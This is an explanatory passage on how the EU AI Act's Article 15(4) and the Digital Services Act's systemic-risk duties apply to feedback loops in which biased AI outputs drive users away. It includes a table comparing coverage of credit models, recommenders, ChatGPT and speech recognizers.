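Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act is a binding rule that explicitly mentions feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

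The rule therefore applies only to high-risk systems that are still learning. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as university admissions and credit checks, and certain safety components of products regulated under the laws in Annex I. A lender's model could fall under the rule if its refusals discouraged one group from applying and it kept learning from the remaining applicants. That seems a natural reading of "biased outputs influencing input", although the article doesn't mention people leaving.

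The phrase "continues to learn" is less clear. It plainly covers a model that updates itself after every decision. But a company that retrains offline and releases a new version each month might argue that each version is fixed, even though the feedback loop works the same way.

The rule does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Routine retraining may not count as a design change, so a lender that released its model in 2027 might be able to keep retraining it for years without coming under Article 15(4).

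Companies also have little guidance on how much reduction is enough. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards and had published only one standard, on quality management. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and an explanatory recital describes this monitoring as key to handling risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend tracking who stops using or applying to a system.

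### Whether the Digital Services Act covers recommenders

The recommenders that motivate most research on user departures are not high-risk under the AI Act. The largest fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their algorithms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains.

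The risks include actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, among them the right to non-discrimination. Chapter 3 of the DSA requires the assessments to consider how recommender systems and data practices contribute to these risks, and to account for regional and linguistic differences. Recital 94 gives the example of adjusting a recommender to prevent biases that discriminate against people in vulnerable situations.

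If a platform's recommender served an ethnic minority so badly that its members left, the platform would therefore have a strong reason to include this in its assessment. The reason is weaker for groups defined only by taste, such as listeners of niche music, because discrimination law protects traits like ethnicity and sex. None of these provisions mentions retention or retraining, so a platform could assess discrimination in its current recommendations without checking who had already left.

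Outsiders may be able to check for the loop. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly request retention data by language across several versions of a recommender. Platforms must also keep the supporting documents for their assessments for at least three years, which covers 36 rounds of monthly retraining.

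Enforcement is harder to judge. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the board's first annual report for summarizing information that was already public. The board's report said it did not assess whether platforms were meeting their obligations.

Chatbots are a borderline case. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the extra duties are due to apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but consider the question unsettled. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its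 social network and not for its messaging.

### Systems outside both laws

The table applies the two laws to ordinary uses of systems like those in the earlier examples.

| System | AI Act, Article 15(4) | DSA risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model that keeps learning | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| YouTube's recommender | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT's search function | No | Yes, by January 2027 |
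| ChatGPT's chat function | No | Unsettled |
| Speech recognizer on a phone | No | No |
| Keyboard autocomplete | No | No |
| Music or dating service with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users | No | No |

A system's purpose can affect how the law treats it. A speech recognizer that scored job interviews could be high-risk, because Annex III includes recruitment. Location matters too, so neither law covers the recommendations that Kuaishou shows to users in China.

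The standard example of the loop, a speech recognizer that loses speakers of a minority accent, falls outside both laws in its everyday use, as does the autocomplete system that Hashimoto and colleagues tested. Article 4a may allow the makers of such products to collect the data needed to find the loop, but neither Article 15(4) nor the DSA's risk rules require them to look for it.
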